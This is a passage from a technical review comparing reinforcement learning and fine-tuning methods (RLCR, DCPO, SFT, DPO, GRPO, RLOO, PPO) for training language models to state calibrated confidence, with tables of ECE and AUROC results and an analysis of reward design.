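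RLCR shows that one combined reward can improve both accuracy and calibration, so the two goals don't fundamentally conflict for stated confidence. Separating the signals could still help on hard questions, because the answer would then get the full correctness reward. Damani and colleagues tested a related idea. They took the model they had trained only on correctness and trained it further on the Brier term alone, applied only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy was 62.0%, ECE was 0.08 compared with RLCR's 0.03, and AUROC was only 0.53. This isn't strong evidence against DCPO, which trains the answer and the confidence together, because this run trained the confidence after the answer and started from a model that already claimed near-certainty almost everywhere.

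DCPO's confidence reward also differs from RLCR's. According to Tan and colleagues, it is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, which isn't a proper scoring rule. If the reward used a single right-or-wrong outcome instead, it would favour stating 0% or 100%. But if the smoothed measure is close to the true chance of success, the best confidence to state is also close to that chance. How well DCPO calibrates a model should therefore depend on how well the smoothed measure estimates the chance of success.

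### SFT, DPO and GRPO on sentences in long answers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, compared SFT, DPO and GRPO for training stated confidence. Their models write a paragraph about a person, place or thing and score each sentence from 0 to 10 for how likely it is to be true. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It. After one epoch of SFT to teach the format, they trained separate copies for one more epoch with each algorithm.

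The SFT data paired the model's own sentences with factuality scores from GPT-4o, which had access to supporting documents. DPO used these scored sentences as the preferred outputs and the same sentences with random wrong scores as the rejected ones. The GRPO reward was mainly the log-likelihood of a sentence's factuality score under the stated confidence, with small additions for factuality and a penalty for bad formatting. GRPO training used group normalisation.

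The table gives the ECE, adapted to graded factuality scores, for the confidence that the models assigned to fixed text. The training data came from WildHallucinations, which covers subjects people had asked chatbots about. Bios consists of biographies, and PopQA covers a wider range of subjects.

| Model and test set | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, WildHallucinations | 0.152 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
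| Llama-3-8B, Bios | 0.258 | 0.073 | 0.042 |
| Llama-3-8B, PopQA | 0.259 | 0.017 | 0.062 |
| Gemma-2-9B, WildHallucinations | 0.122 | 0.013 | 0.056 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bios | 0.251 | 0.073 | 0.111 |
| Gemma-2-9B, PopQA | 0.326 | 0.132 | 0.181 |

SFT had the highest ECE in every row and in all six comparisons where the models wrote their own text. DPO had a lower ECE than GRPO in nine of these 12 comparisons. By contrast, Xie and colleagues found SFT far better calibrated than DPO and GRPO.

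Much of the contradiction may come from what each experiment measured. Xie and colleagues measured the probability of "Yes", which log loss trains directly. Zhang and colleagues took the number the model was most likely to write. Suppose 60% of a group of similar sentences have a factuality score of 10 and the rest have a score of 4, so the average is 7.6. A model trained optimally with SFT gives "10" a probability of 0.6. That probability is perfectly calibrated as a forecast of the label, but the model's most likely answer is "10" every time. The log-likelihood reward is highest for "8", the whole number nearest the average.

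This explains why GRPO could beat SFT, but not why DPO could. With random wrong scores as the rejected outputs, DPO's optimum favours the most common score even more strongly than SFT's does. DPO may instead have benefited from the sentences in each pair being identical, which means nearly all of its training signal concerns the scores, whereas SFT spreads its loss over every word of the paragraph.

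Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the problem to ordinary SFT treating every wrong number as equally wrong. If the label is 10, writing "9" is no better than writing "0". Their GRPO reward takes the distance from the label into account. For a true sentence about King's College, Cambridge, the GRPO model's most likely scores ran in order from 10 down to 0, while the SFT model put 10 first, followed by 0, 1, 4 and 8. However, they show only two such sentences, and an SFT loss that did account for distance made calibration worse, with an ECE of 0.198 instead of 0.152. Ignoring distance is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem.

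The training labels also came from different judges. GPT-4o scored the SFT and DPO data and judged the test answers, while a frozen copy of the model scored GRPO's outputs. When Llama-3-8B labelled the data for all three methods, ECE on fixed text from WildHallucinations was 0.090 for SFT, 0.098 for DPO and 0.025 for GRPO. So DPO no longer had a lower ECE than SFT there, though it still ranked sentences better. On text the models wrote themselves, the figures were much closer, at 0.095 for SFT, 0.078 for DPO and 0.082 for GRPO.

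The order also changed on short questions from TriviaQA. SFT's stated confidence was closest to its accuracy on average, with an ECE of 0.020, compared with 0.063 for GRPO and 0.069 for DPO. But its confidence was the worst at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.563, compared with 0.692 for GRPO and 0.712 for DPO.

Changing GRPO's reward also changed calibration. On the fixed WildHallucinations text, ECE was 0.025 with the log-likelihood reward, 0.087 with a reward based on the squared difference between confidence and factuality, and 0.108 with one based on the absolute difference.

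Group normalisation probably biases confidence less here than in the experiments on chance events, where it made forecasts severely overconfident. This may explain the low figure for log-likelihood. In those experiments, every output in a group was scored against the same random outcome. Here, each output contains different sentences with their own graded scores, and the reward averages over the sentences, so a single outcome doesn't determine the spread of rewards. Measuring the remaining bias would require a run without normalisation.

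### GRPO, RLOO and PPO in agents that predict failure

At each step of a task, it is useful for an agent to estimate the probability that it will eventually complete the task. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state this probability on household tasks, text games and simulated online shopping. Hathidara compared three algorithms on recorded shopping attempts, using the same reward for each. The reward favoured higher confidence on successful attempts than on failed ones and included a small bonus for staying away from 0 and 1.

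| Algorithm | AUROC, first run | AUROC, second run |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.613 | 0.676 |
| RLOO | 0.801 | 0.876 |
| PPO | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The PPO result is weak evidence of how PPO affects calibration, because the model never learned to write its confidence in the required format. Each missing value was counted as 0.5, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Hathidara attributes the failure to the value model, which started untrained and produced large, noisy advantages for about the first 15 updates.

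The gap between RLOO and GRPO is harder to explain. With groups of eight and no normalisation, each GRPO advantage is seven eighths of its RLOO value, so the two methods should behave almost identically. Group normalisation could cause a difference, since all eight outputs in a group shared one recorded outcome, as in the forecasting experiments. The runs used the GRPO implementation in TRL, an open-source library that makes normalisation optional. If it was on, the result would be evidence against normalisation for agents too. If it was off, the gap is likely due to other differences between the implementations, or to chance.

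Neither possibility bears directly on calibration, because both the reward and AUROC depend mainly on the order of the confidences. A separate comparison of six reward terms for confidence has the same limitation. All six gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 without any such term, and the paper concludes that having a calibration term matters more than its form. That conclusion holds for ranking. However, one of the six terms was the absolute difference between confidence and correctness, which is optimized by a confidence of 0 or 1, so measuring ECE might have shown a difference between it and the proper scoring rules.

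Hathidara also used GRPO, with groups of six and no normalisation, to train agents while they acted in the household tasks. Four rewards based on the Brier score lowered ECE over all steps from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, while the task completion rate stayed at about 20%. A control run that rewarded only task success and correct formatting left ECE at 0.429.

Most of this improvement came from learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts last longer. The untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. Training also made the agents somewhat better at separating success from failure in the first three steps, where AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. This gain came from recognising which tasks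 they would fail, and they didn't get detectably better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

The reward itself can account for some of the remaining error. One of the four versions added $0.4s(1-s)$ to the Brier reward to keep confidence away from 0 and 1. With this bonus, the best confidence for a true probability $p$ is

$$s = \frac{p + 0.2}{1.4},$$

not $p$. At a success rate of 5.7%, the average would be 18.4%, and the trained agent's average was 16.1%. The agreement was worse over the first three steps, where the formula gives 29% and the agent's average was 19%. Still, adding a bonus to a proper scoring rule can stop it from being proper.

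### SFT on confidence before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence values that the model sometimes writes. Suppose a model states a confidence below 80% in 1% of its responses. A group of 32 responses then contains such a value only 28% of the time, and in the other groups the reward can't favour low confidence over high. If SFT first raises the share to 20%, almost every group contains one. SFT on confidence can therefore widen the range of values that reinforcement learning explores.

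GRPO with a Brier term barely moved stated confidence in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, plausibly because the model sampled only a narrow range of confidence values. The SFT stage in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* lowered stated confidence, so later reinforcement learning would sample low values more often. Starting with SFT isn't always necessary, though, since RLCR worked without it on the pre-trained Qwen2.5-7B, even though that model's average stated confidence was initially about 93%.

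Before their mathematics run, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 of its own solutions, with analyses of their uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The analyses contained no confidence scores, so they taught the model how to examine a solution rather than which numbers to write. RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.78 with this fine-tuning and 0.67 without it, and ECE fell from 0.10 to 0.08.

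On other subjects, the extra SFT stage lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer while reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a prompt instruction not to insert numbers when the question was unrelated to mathematics brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.
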